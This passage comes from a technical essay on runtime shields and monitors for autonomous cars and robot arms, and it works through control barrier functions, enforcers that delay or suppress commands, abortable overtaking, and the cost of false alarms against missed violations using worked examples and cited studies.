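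A longer prediction also can't replace a winning region, because the robot may avoid every collision within five steps and still enter a position from which it can't escape. In one simulated factory mission, the robot couldn't find an acceptable new plan in time among a dense group of pedestrians, and it hit someone. The rule is also uncertain, since a program derived it from recorded behaviour. When Nukapotula and colleagues checked it against 1,696 simulated contacts with people, it flagged only about 52% of them, and the shield can't prevent a collision that its rule doesn't count as a violation.

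### Braking by degrees

So far the car could only accelerate, hold its speed or brake fully. Real brakes allow anything in between, and for such continuous actions engineers often use control barrier functions, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention as the usual tool in continuous systems. A control barrier function is a number that is zero or positive wherever the system can still stay safe. For the overtaking example, a suitable function is the margin that would remain after full braking:

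h = 5 − d − v²/4.

If the car brakes at u m/s², h falls at a rate of v(1 − u/2). Full braking, u = 2, keeps it constant. The shield requires that h never fall faster than γh, where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never becomes negative. Solving for u gives

u ≥ 2(1 − γh/v).

While the car holds its speed, h is 4 metres at 3 seconds, 2 metres at 3.5 seconds and zero at 4 seconds. With γ = 1 per second, the shield starts braking gently at 3 seconds and gradually brakes harder. With γ = 2 it starts at 3.5 seconds, and with very large values it starts at 4 seconds and brakes fully, like the shield from the game. In general, it starts braking 1/γ seconds before the point of no return. At each moment, it applies whichever level of braking is closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet the condition.

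This enforces "always" rules such as □[0,10](d ≤ 5), with the condition switched off after 10 seconds. "Eventually" rules need a limit that moves. Suppose a car that is 1 metre ahead must be at least 5 metres behind at some point in the next 4 seconds, ◇[0,4](d ≤ −5), and that the shield can set the relative speed directly. The shield can impose the limit d ≤ 1 − 1.5t, which reaches −5 at 4 seconds, so a car that stays within it obeys the rule. But the shield would also correct a driver who waits for 2 seconds and then falls back at 3 m/s, even though this driver would meet the deadline. The moving limit is stricter than the rule, so the shield interferes more than it needs to.

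When several rules apply, each adds a condition on u, and the shield is safe only if there is always a braking pressure that meets them all. The guarantee also depends on the braking limit assumed in h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 1 m/s², h is still 4 metres at 3 seconds, although that is already the point of no return.

### From camera images to two numbers

A learned policy may drive from camera images, while the shield in the example uses only the lead and the relative speed. Users of Pranger and Könighofer's library have to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the shield's simplified model. The safety proof starts from that state, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the translation. If the function underestimates the lead by 2 metres, the shield brakes at 4.5 seconds instead of 4, and the car ends up 7 metres ahead.

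Simplifying the model keeps the game small, and the model can leave out the colour of the other car without harm. But if it leaves out whether the road is wet, a shield that must be safe on every road has to assume braking of 1 m/s² and act by 3 seconds. On a dry road, a driver could still obey the rule by braking fully at 3.5 seconds, but the shield will already have braked. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield stays safe with a simplified model. Their proof that it doesn't exclude the best safe policies also requires every history in the simplified model to correspond to only one real history, and this condition fails when the model omits the state of the road.

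## Can an act be held back, broken off or judged at its start?

A shield that brakes at 4 seconds also stops some drivers who were about to drop back. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by keeping an act from taking effect until its type is clear, starting only acts that the system can still break off, or replacing the rule with one about how the act begins.

### Holding back a message

In runtime enforcement, a program called an enforcer sits between a system and its environment and changes the system's output so that it obeys a rule. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, describe enforcers that suppress, insert or replace events. In one example, a server must answer each request before it accepts another, and the enforcer suppresses a second request that comes too early. Aceto and colleagues prove that suppression alone can enforce every rule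 in the safety part of their logic.

Other enforcers delay events. Suppose a bank's program may confirm a payment only if its next step is to record it. After the confirmation, a monitor reports "?", because the record may or may not follow. An enforcer can hold the confirmation until the record arrives, then release both. If the program crashes first, the customer never receives a confirmation for an unrecorded payment.

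Holding back a message until the verdict is settled requires only a short wait and a little memory, because a stored message has not yet affected anyone. But the event that settles the verdict must not depend on the stored message. If a program holds back a confirmation until the payment is recorded, but records the payment only after the customer acknowledges the confirmation, the program and the customer will wait for each other forever.

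Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, define the two main requirements for an enforcer:

- Soundness: the output satisfies the rule at every moment.
- Transparency: if the output so far would still satisfy the rule with the next event added, the enforcer passes that event on unchanged. It also inserts nothing while the output complies.

An enforcer that blocked every payment would be sound but not transparent. An enforcer can store the confirmation and still be transparent, because output containing a confirmation without a record would not comply.

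### Delaying an acceleration

Sarwar and colleagues test their enforcer on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead. At the start it is 95 metres behind and driving at 10 m/s, while the car ahead drives at 13.9 m/s. A faulty controller sends commands to accelerate at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, to hold speed at 6 seconds and to accelerate again at 9. Without an enforcer, the gap would fall below 10 metres after about 14.4 seconds.

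The enforcer uses an automaton that permits acceleration only when the gap is more than 100 metres:

| Time in seconds | Gap in metres | Controller's order | Enforcer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | withholds the order |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | – | releases it |
| 2.00 and 3.00 | over 100 | accelerate | passes both orders on |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | – | inserts "hold speed" |
| 6.00 | 95.6 | hold speed | passes it on |
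| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | withholds the order |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | – | drops it and inserts "slow down" |

The first delay lasts 0.29 seconds because the gap must grow by another 1.1 metres and is growing at 3.9 metres a second. When the run ends at 15 seconds, the gap is still 55.6 metres.

The 10-metre rule didn't require that first delay. By Sarwar and colleagues' formula, a car 98.9 metres behind could safely drive at about 35 m/s, and this one was driving at only 10 m/s. The enforcer is transparent only with respect to its automaton, whose limits are much stricter than the 10-metre rule requires.

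Their test of whether a rule can be enforced is too weak. It requires only that, from every state that hasn't yet violated the rule, some command leads to another state that doesn't violate it. "Carry on as before" counts as a command and takes no time in their model, so a car 11 metres behind the vehicle ahead and closing at 19 m/s can pass the test. Solving a game, as in the previous section, would show that this car can no longer be guaranteed to stop in time.

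### Why a car cannot wait

When this enforcer withholds an order, it sends a "stutter", which keeps the previous order in force. The simulated car could wait safely for 0.29 seconds because the gap was growing. The car overtaking on the right has no harmless default. If an enforcer withholds its next order at 4 seconds, the car keeps gaining 4 metres a second and passes the 5-metre mark a second later.

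The enforcer also can't hold back the other vehicle. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a system's outputs, which an enforcer can suppress or change, from its inputs, which come from the environment. An enforcer can close the port on which a program receives messages, but it can't choose what others send. For a car, the other driver's braking is an input, and the enforcer has no port it can close to block it.

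An enforcer can delay the point of no return by slowing the car down. Suppose it brakes fully at 3 seconds, when the car is 3 metres behind, and stops braking once the car is gaining only 1 m/s. The car is then 0.75 metres ahead, at 4.5 seconds. Full braking from 1 m/s needs only 0.25 metres, so the car can continue at that rate until its lead is 4.75 metres. The point of no return moves from 4 seconds to 8.5 seconds.

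If the enforcer keeps braking until the relative speed is zero, the car stays alongside with a lead of 1 metre, and the verdict can remain "?" indefinitely. The extra time is useful if a later event may settle the verdict, such as traffic becoming congested, which makes passing on the right legal. Otherwise the car just stays beside the other vehicle, where it may block traffic or sit in the other driver's blind spot.

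### Releasing part of a movement

A robot arm is easier to pause because it can usually stop in mid-air. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, add a shield to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The network proposes several actions at a time, and the shield works like this:

1. Predict where the gripper and any object it carries will be after each of the next five actions, which together last a quarter of a second.
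2. Measure the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle at each step.
3. Release only the actions before the first step at which this distance is 6.67 centimetres or less.
4. If this blocks even the first action, move the arm briefly up and away from the obstacle, then check again with new images.

The threshold is a margin of 1.51 centimetres plus an allowance for the furthest the arm can move in five steps. The shield can't forbid all contact, because the arm has to touch the things it picks up, so it infers the target and destination from the instruction and treats most other objects as obstacles. Depending on the instruction, it may permit a movement towards a bowl as a delivery or forbid the same movement as a collision.

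Wang and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated episodes with a policy that had already been trained on safe demonstrations. The last row of the table follows from the other two:

| Share of episodes | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| At least one violation | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| Task finished without a violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| No violation, but task not finished | 22.1% | 68.3% |

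The shield prevented most violations but barely increased the number of episodes that ended in a safe success, possibly because the policy itself doesn't change and may propose much the same movement again after a retreat. With a version of the policy without safety training, the share of safe successes rose from 6.7% to 14.6%, and violations fell from 71.1% to 22.7%. On a real robot carrying a carrot past an obstacle, the number of runs completed without contact rose from 0 to 20 out of 20.

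### Starting only what can be stopped

A system that can't hold an act back may still be able to break it off. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that switches between keeping its lane, following, overtaking and aborting. In the simulation, a car with a target speed of 10 m/s comes up behind one driving at 5 m/s. It starts to overtake at 9.9 seconds and aborts at 12.8 because of a possible collision. It then brakes sharply until it is slower than the other car and merges back behind it. At 23.7 seconds it tries again and succeeds.

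The simulation shows that the planner can carry out an abort, but not that an abort is always possible. Simple rules of thumb determine when to start and when to abort, and Palatti and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions are difficult. Their car also detects other traffic only within 20 metres. If it and an oncoming car were both driving at 10 m/s, they would close that distance in one second.

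Some invented numbers show how much time an abort can need. A car at 20 m/s overtakes a lorry at 15 m/s on a two-lane road. It pulls out 15 metres behind the lorry and can move back in once it is 15 metres ahead. To abort, it brakes at 5 m/s² for 2 seconds, until it is driving at 10 m/s, and then falls back at 5 metres a second. The table gives the time it still needs in the oncoming lane:

| Lead over the lorry in metres | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
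|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to finish | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Seconds to abort | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At first, aborting the overtaking manoeuvre is quicker than finishing it, but finishing becomes quicker once the car is less than 5 metres behind the lorry. The worst moment is at exactly 5 metres behind, when both take 4 seconds. If an oncoming car will arrive in 3 seconds at that point, the driver has no safe choice left. A planner designed to keep a safe option available must therefore check this moment before it starts to overtake.

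### When breaking off does harm

An abort adds to the trace but doesn't delete anything from it. This doesn't matter for the rule against overtaking on the right, because a car that draws level and then drops back hasn't broken it. But a driver who crosses a solid line to overtake has already broken a rule, and crosses the line again when aborting.

Stopping halfway is sometimes worse than finishing. If a driver enters a crossing in front of a pedestrian and then stops on it, the car stays in the forbidden state longer than if it had driven on. A surgeon who stops after the first incision has injured the patient without treating anything. But a bank's program can reverse a half-finished transfer, as long as nobody has spent the money.

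Other people can also make it dangerous to abort an act after it has begun. If the driver behind the lorry moves into the gap that the overtaking car has left, the car can no longer return there. The second row of the table then no longer applies, and the overtaking driver may need up to 6 seconds to leave the oncoming lane instead of 4.

### Judging the start

A rule about the start of an act can be judged without waiting for the act to finish. Rule 162 of the UK Highway Code tells drivers to make sure, before overtaking, that the road is sufficiently clear ahead. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned this rule into a test that a program runs as the car crosses the centre line. The distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle must exceed a "safe distance ahead", which they calculate from a model of pulling out, passing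 and cutting back in.

The required distance depends on how the driver intends to overtake. A driver who keeps large clearances and steers gently needs more road than one who cuts in sharply. Harper and colleagues therefore calculated it for three driving styles and applied each version to three simulated runs. In every run the car overtook a parked vehicle along the same path, and both it and the oncoming car drove at 25 mph:

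| Outcome of the run | Clear road in metres | Relaxed style | Medium style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended safely | 76.4 | fail | pass | pass |
| Cars came within 1 metre | 58.3 | fail | fail | pass |
| Head-on collision | 35.6 | fail | fail | fail |

The relaxed version forbids an act that ended well, and the aggressive version permits a near miss. The medium version judges all three runs correctly, but the simulated car was driving in roughly that style. A tester who sees a car only from outside may not know which style its software uses. Harper and colleagues note that the tester could assume the most cautious style, but would then judge some safe manoeuvres to be failures.

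The rule about overtaking on the right has the same problem. Its start condition could be a ban on drawing level on the right. The verdict on the car in the example would then be "false" at sample 3, three seconds earlier than before. But if 70 of 100 drivers who draw level then drop back, those 70 would also get the verdict "false".

A milder condition would limit the speed at which a driver may draw level. A car 5 metres behind has 10 metres in which to stop gaining, so with full braking it can obey the original rule if it is gaining at no more than √(4 × 10) ≈ 6.3 m/s. The car in the example is gaining at only 4 m/s, so it meets this condition, but it then overtakes anyway.

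A start condition can also fail because the driver lacks information. Harper and colleagues analysed a video in which the road looked clear when the driver pulled out. About six seconds later, an oncoming car emerged from behind a slight dip and a bend, and the driver had to abort. The researchers point out that the test should have counted only the road the driver could see, and they recommend repeating safety checks throughout the manoeuvre, since a car that checked only at the start might have crashed.

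A driver who can't abort the manoeuvre needs to see further ahead than one who can. In the lorry example, suppose a hidden oncoming car is also driving at 20 m/s, so the two cars approach each other at 40 m/s. A driver who can't abort needs to see 240 metres (6 seconds) ahead when pulling out. A driver who keeps checking and can always return behind the lorry needs to see only 160 metres (4 seconds) ahead throughout the manoeuvre.

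## When is it worth acting on an inconclusive verdict?

Suppose 100 drivers have reached the position in the example, 3 metres behind the other vehicle at 3 seconds, and recordings suggest that 30 will overtake on the right. A shield could brake all 100 vehicles now, although 70 drivers would have dropped back anyway, or it could brake none and allow 30 violations. The better choice depends on how much worse a violation is than needless braking.

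### The price of a needless stop

Let p be the probability of a violation, c the cost of a needless stop and m the cost of a violation that nobody prevents. Stopping an act costs c only if the act would have been lawful, so the average cost is (1 − p)c. Letting it go costs pm on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > c/(c + m).

With c = 1 and m = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The drivers in the example are far above it, at 30%. For every 100 drivers, braking for all of them gives a total loss of 70, and letting them all go gives a loss of 30 × 19 = 570. Letting them go would be better only if a violation were less than 70/30 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop.

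This rule assumes that a stop always works. If stopping prevents only a fraction q of violations, the threshold becomes c/(c + qm), which is about 9.5% for q = 0.5. A shield whose stops are less effective should therefore wait for stronger evidence, unless it can act earlier.

The 5% applies to a single decision, not to the monitor's false-alarm rate, which is the share of lawful drives that it stops. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drives would end in a violation and a monitor prevents all 40. Since preventing one violation justifies up to 19 needless stops, the monitor could needlessly stop up to 40 × 19 = 760 of the 960 lawful drives before it did more harm than good. If only one drive in 1,000 would end in a violation, the limit is 19 needless stops, so the acceptable false-alarm rate is lower when violations are rarer.

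### What waiting is worth

Before the point of no return, the shield can also postpone its decision. Suppose 50 of the 70 lawful drivers visibly ease off between 3 and 4 seconds. That leaves 50 drivers to decide about at 4 seconds, 30 of whom will overtake. But the shield must now brake twice as hard, which raises the penalty for a needless stop from 1 to 2. If such hard braking fails in 5% of cases, the shield fails to prevent an average of 1.5 of the 30 violations.

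| Cost for 100 drivers | Brake at 3 seconds | Brake at 4 seconds | Never brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | 70 × 1 = 70 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 0 |
| Violations | 0 | 1.5m | 30m |
| Total if m = 1 | 70 | 41.5 | 30 |
| Total if m = 19 | 70 | 68.5 | 570 |
| Total if m = 190 | 70 | 325 | 5,700 |

Waiting until 4 seconds gives the lowest expected loss if m is between about 1.4 and 20. If m is higher, the shield should brake at 3 seconds, because the risk of the brakes failing outweighs the needless stops that waiting could avoid. At m = 19, the one-shot rule would brake at 3 seconds, since 30% is above its 5% threshold, but waiting gives a slightly lower expected loss.

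Waiting helps only if new information could change the shield's decision. If none of the lawful drivers eased off before 4 seconds, braking then would give a total loss of 140 + 28.5 = 168.5, far more than braking at 3 seconds.

### Early or accurate?

Machine learning researchers study this trade-off as early classification of time series. A program receives measurements one by one and must name the class of the series, such as "will pass" or "will drop back", before the series is complete. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, add a penalty for naming the wrong class to a penalty for delay. The best moment to decide is the one with the lowest total, but the program can identify it only after the series has ended. It therefore faces an optimal stopping problem, in which it must either decide now or wait for more after each measurement.

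A myopic program considers only the evidence it has, for example by deciding as soon as its confidence in one class reaches a fixed level. In *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) developed programs that also estimate how much they would learn by waiting and compare this with the penalty for delay. They base this estimate on what happened later in similar training series. Grouping these series by the classifier's confidence worked better than grouping them by shape. In the example, a myopic shield with m = 19 would brake at 3 seconds, whereas one that looks ahead would calculate the 68.5 and wait.

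Researchers usually test these programs by penalising every error equally and increasing the penalty for delay at a steady rate. Renault and colleagues object that many real problems don't fit this pattern. In maintenance, for example, missing a critical fault is much worse than a false alarm, and the harm from delay may grow exponentially. For a forbidden act, delay does little harm until the point of no return, and then the harm rises sharply.

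Scores that ignore the consequences of wrong verdicts can favour useless monitors. One common score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of the series that the monitor did not need. A monitor that declares every driver lawful at the start prevents nothing, but it is right about 70 of the 100 drivers and needs none of the 10 seconds, so it scores 0.82. The shield that waits until 4 seconds classifies 80 drivers correctly and leaves 60% of the time unused, so it scores only 0.69.

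*Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (2026), a paper about meltwater lakes, points out that most programs also use the same earliness policy for all classes. A shield needs a different policy for each of its two classes. It must recognise "will pass" by 4 seconds, but it never has to commit to "will drop back", because it can let the driver continue and still brake a moment later.

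In *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) mention braking a car as one use of early classification, but doubt that any published method would work in practice. They argue that the algorithms depend on unjustified assumptions and would produce many false positives and false negatives, even if their test results looked nearly perfect. A reply, *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), defends the problem itself, because a doctor considering a risky operation has to weigh the benefit of a clearer diagnosis against the harm of waiting.

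Both sides can be right, because the tests for a real problem can still be misleading. Renault and colleagues cite a count in which 71% of the reference datasets contained normalised series, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaling uses the whole series, including the part the program isn't supposed to know yet. The car that keeps gaining for 10 seconds and the one whose driver brakes after 4 are both 3 metres behind at 3 seconds. After normalisation over the 10 seconds, the first car's value at that moment is −0.63 and the second's is 0.43. A program could therefore tell the cars apart at 3 seconds in the test, but it couldn't do so on the road.

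### How late is too late?

A formula gives the point of no return for the car, but friction and contact are much harder to model, so Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, found the point of no return for their robot arm by experiment. The arm moves an object on a flat tray at full speed, and the run fails if the object falls off. They replayed each failed run with an emergency stop at the halfway point, then tried a later stop if the object stayed on and an earlier one if it fell. They kept halving the interval until they found the latest stop that worked.

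An alarm after that moment counts as a false positive in their tests, even though the object does fall. They also penalise early alarms by scoring each one as its time divided by the time of the latest useful stop. For the car, an alarm at 3 seconds would score 3/4 = 0.75 and one at 4 seconds would score 1. Any delay between an alarm with a perfect score and the stop would therefore make the stop useless.

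On 254 runs of a real robot, one version of the monitor caught 98.5% of the failures, and 94.4% of its alarms were correct and in time. On average, these alarms came after 93% of the available time had passed. The comparison methods caught every failure, but only because they raised an alarm on every run, after no more than about 30% of the available time.

The monitor can also slow the arm in proportion to the risk. In one demonstration, the movement should have taken 1.2 seconds, but the object fell after about 0.86. With graded slowing, the arm finished in 1.3 seconds without dropping it. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. In this run, a reliable estimate of the risk reduced the delay from at least 0.6 seconds to 0.1.

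*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the last useful moment for an alarm by what the robot itself can still repair. The robot's policy plans up to 50 actions at a time and carries them out without looking at new camera images. A second network predicts what the cameras should show if the actions go to plan. If the images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the remaining actions, while the robot continues with the old ones for about 0.3 seconds. The irreversibility time is the earliest moment after which none of the tested rewrites can save the task, so an alarm is in time only if the new actions can start before then.

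Liu and colleagues disturbed the simulated robot, for example by pushing it or moving an object. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the runs that would have failed. Without information about the planned actions, it did so in 48.6% of them, because it couldn't distinguish expected changes in the images from unexpected ones.

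A repair can fail even when the alarm is timely. A single rewrite rescued only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it spoiled 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. If a lost success counts as much as a gained one, these figures can replace c and m in the one-shot rule. The rewrite is then worthwhile if the probability of failure when the alarm sounds exceeds 2.8/(2.8 + 16.9) ≈ 14%. For a cruder rewrite, which rescued 12.8% and spoiled 3.7%, the threshold is 22%.

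### Second chances from a saved state

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined what robots could still achieve at each point of an attempt. They recorded 1,562 simulated attempts by two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, of which 262 failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, so they could return to a saved state, try something and see how the attempt ended. They ran 128,340 such branches.

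Two interventions were tried. In "continue", the policy carried on with small random changes to its movements. In "recover", a fixed script made the arm pause, put down anything it was holding and pull back before the policy took over again. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state from which at least one available intervention has at least a 50% chance of completing the task in the remaining time. The estimate of that chance is cautious, so a state doesn't qualify if exactly half its branches succeed.

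On the harder version of the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures contained a recoverable state when the only option was to let the policy continue, but 34 did when the script was also available. Whether a situation is lost therefore depends partly on what the shield can do about it. The script wasn't always better than continuing, though. When the researchers weakened the policy with strong random disturbances, 51 of 87 failures contained a state recoverable by continuing, and only 41 contained one recoverable by the script.

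Recovery can also become possible again after a point when it would have failed. In 8 of 20 failures studied more closely, the script's chance of success did not simply decline with time. The search method of Shangguan and colleagues, however, assumes that once a stop comes too late, every later stop does too. This is plausible for an object sliding off a tray, but a hard stop can make an object slide, so a later, gentler stop might still work.

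### Counting the cost of each alarm

The second half of *RESCUE* is about cost. After an alarm, someone stops the attempt, resets the scene and lets the robot start again. One reset is the unit of cost, and a successful attempt of median length costs a tenth of that. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculate the false-alarm rate at which obeying the monitor costs exactly as much as ignoring it:

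f* = p/(1 − p) × d·k·(T − t)/(Δ + C).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, k the cost of one step, T the length of a failed attempt and t the average step at which the alarm comes. C is the average cost of completing the task without a monitor. Δ is the cost of a reset minus the cost of the steps that the stopped attempt would still have needed.

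The two kinds of alarm have very different effects. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so an alarm saves only the remaining steps. A false alarm adds a reset and a new start. The table applies the formula to a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time:

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail, p | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures with an alarm, d | 87.9% | 51.9% |
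| Steps saved, T − t | 220 − 133.0 = 87.0 | 220 − 129.3 = 90.7 |
| Cost of one step, k | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| Saved by stopping a failure, k(T − t) | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Cost of a false alarm, Δ + C | 1.241 | 1.196 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, f* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, each false alarm uses up the equivalent of 1.241 resets: 1 for the reset itself and 0.297 for completing the task afresh, minus 0.056 for the 54 steps that the stopped attempt would still have needed. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail, and the monitor stops about 121 of these early. This saves the equivalent of 10.8 resets, which 9 false alarms would more than use up. At the actual rate, there would be about 63 false alarms, which would use up 78 resets. Per completed task, acting on the monitor's alarms took 0.0835 more resets than ignoring them (95% confidence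 interval 0.029 to 0.139).

Even an ideal detector, which recognised every failure at the first step, would have been worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on which successful attempts it stopped. The researchers had tuned the monitor for a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common target, so it would not have been worth using even if it had met that target exactly.

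None of the four types of monitor tested demonstrably saved anything on these two main sets of attempts. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13 but still produced no clear gain. The usual measures of accuracy and timing would not have revealed this, because they favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, whereas none of the 15 cost comparisons with never intervening did. For OpenVLA-OFT, a rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt still running at step 168 had a cost only 0.0038 resets higher than doing nothing.

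Monitors were worth using in some of the tests with the weakened policy, which failed more often. A monitor that reads the policy's internal activity led to fewer resets per completed task than never intervening in three of six evaluations. The largest saving, 0.0431 resets per completed task, came in a set where 34% of attempts failed. That is 0.52 failures for every success, compared with 0.16 in the first column of the table, so there is much more to gain for each false alarm.

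### If failure means a forbidden act

All these experiments took place in simulation, and all 262 failures were timeouts, meaning the robot had not finished by step 220. Stopping it early saved only some time. The formula contains no penalty for a forbidden act, and adding one changes the result completely.

Suppose that each failure is a violation whose harm is equivalent to h resets, and that every alarm comes early enough to prevent it. Stopping a failure then saves h more than before. C also rises, by h·p/(1 − p), because a false alarm leads to a new attempt, which may itself end in a violation. With the other numbers for OpenVLA-OFT unchanged, the break-even rate becomes:

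| Harm of a violation, in resets | 0 | 1 | 5 | 19 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.0% | 10.9% | 34.9% | 62.6% | 81.6% |

The monitor stops 7.25% of lawful attempts, and acting on its verdicts is worthwhile if a violation does at least as much harm as about 0.6 resets. If violations are grave, the monitor could stop most lawful attempts and still be worth acting on, but that share must stay below 87.9%, the share of violations it detects. If it stopped lawful and unlawful attempts equally often, acting on it would only lead to more attempts, and the same proportion of completed attempts would be violations.

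The calculation favours the monitor because it assumes that every alarm comes in time. In the experiment, the average alarm on a failure came at step 133, while the median recoverability horizon was step 64 even with the script available. The calculation also assumes that the robot must eventually complete the task. If the operator can abandon the task, a needless stop doesn't expose anyone to another risky attempt, and a higher false-alarm rate may be acceptable.

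### A shield that stopped nearly everything

A broken shield can look excellent if we count only the violations it prevents. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report an example from their own work in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. They injected unsafe commands into six simulated robot tasks and ran each task 50 times with the shield on and 50 times with it off. The shield removed 98% to 100% of the violations on the five single-arm tasks and 34.9% on the sixth, which used two arms, but the success rate with the shield on was 0.0% on all six tasks.

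The cause was a forbidden zone in the wrong place. The zone extended 5 centimetres from the centre of the workspace in each direction, and the program added a margin of 8 centimetres. The arm had to work in this area, but whenever it was there, the shield replaced the entire command with zeros. This happened on 75% to 100% of all steps. The result on the sixth task was poor instead because the shield checked the position of only one of the two arms.

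The success rates are weaker evidence than they seem. Five of the tasks also had a success rate of 0.0% without the shield, and four of these used untrained policies. Only the two-arm task ever succeeded without the shield, and its rate fell from 2.0% to 0.0% with it, a difference of one attempt out of 50. The share of discarded commands is clearer evidence that the shield was preventing the robot from working.

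Qin and colleagues missed the problem in their first evaluation because they recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task. They recommend checking that a shield permits at least one movement already known to be good. For the overtaking shield, engineers could replay drives in which the driver draws level and drops back, and count how many the shield interrupts.

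### Stopping by default

Without a trustworthy value of p, a designer can choose the shield's default by comparing the worst outcomes. A needless stop causes a loss of at most c and a violation causes a loss of m, so if m is larger, the cautious choice is to stop. When violations are rare, this default leads to large total losses. If one drive in 1,000 would end in a violation, c is 1 and m is 19, stopping every drive causes a loss of 999 to prevent a loss of 19.

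The case for stopping is strongest when the harm is grave and irreversible but stopping is neither. With c = 1 and m = 9,999, the threshold is 0.01%, and hardly any monitor can show that a risk is that small. A conformal guarantee at this level would need at least 9,999 calibration runs. Monitors can also perform much worse than planned. In *RESCUE*, one version of the monitor that reads the policy's internal activity had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. A similar error in the miss rate would be disastrous here. Stopping early can also be gentler and more reliable, as in the example with m = 190.

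Letting undecided acts proceed makes more sense when most of them turn out to be lawful and the violation is minor or easy to correct. A false alarm stops someone who would have done nothing wrong, such as the 70 drivers who were going to drop back. Stopping an act may also be dangerous, for example if it leaves a car in the oncoming lane, and it prevents anyone from finding out how the act would have ended.

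Both defaults still need better estimates. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe uncertainty-based intervention as still immature in their survey of robot safety, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, and call for research on choosing interventions in a calibrated way.

A shield may also be able to gain time by slowing the car at 3 seconds, which in the earlier example moved the point of no return from 4 seconds to 8.5. Suppose slowing a lawful driver carries a penalty of 0.2, and the same 50 drivers then show that they mean to drop back. If stopping each of the other 20 lawful drivers adds a penalty of 1, the total for all 100 drivers is 70 × 0.2 + 20 × 1 = 34, about half the penalty for braking fully at 3 or 4 seconds with m = 19. This works only if the shield can still recognise what the drivers intend. While the shield is slowing the car, the speed looks much the same whether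 or not the driver eases off, so the shield would have to monitor the accelerator pedal instead.
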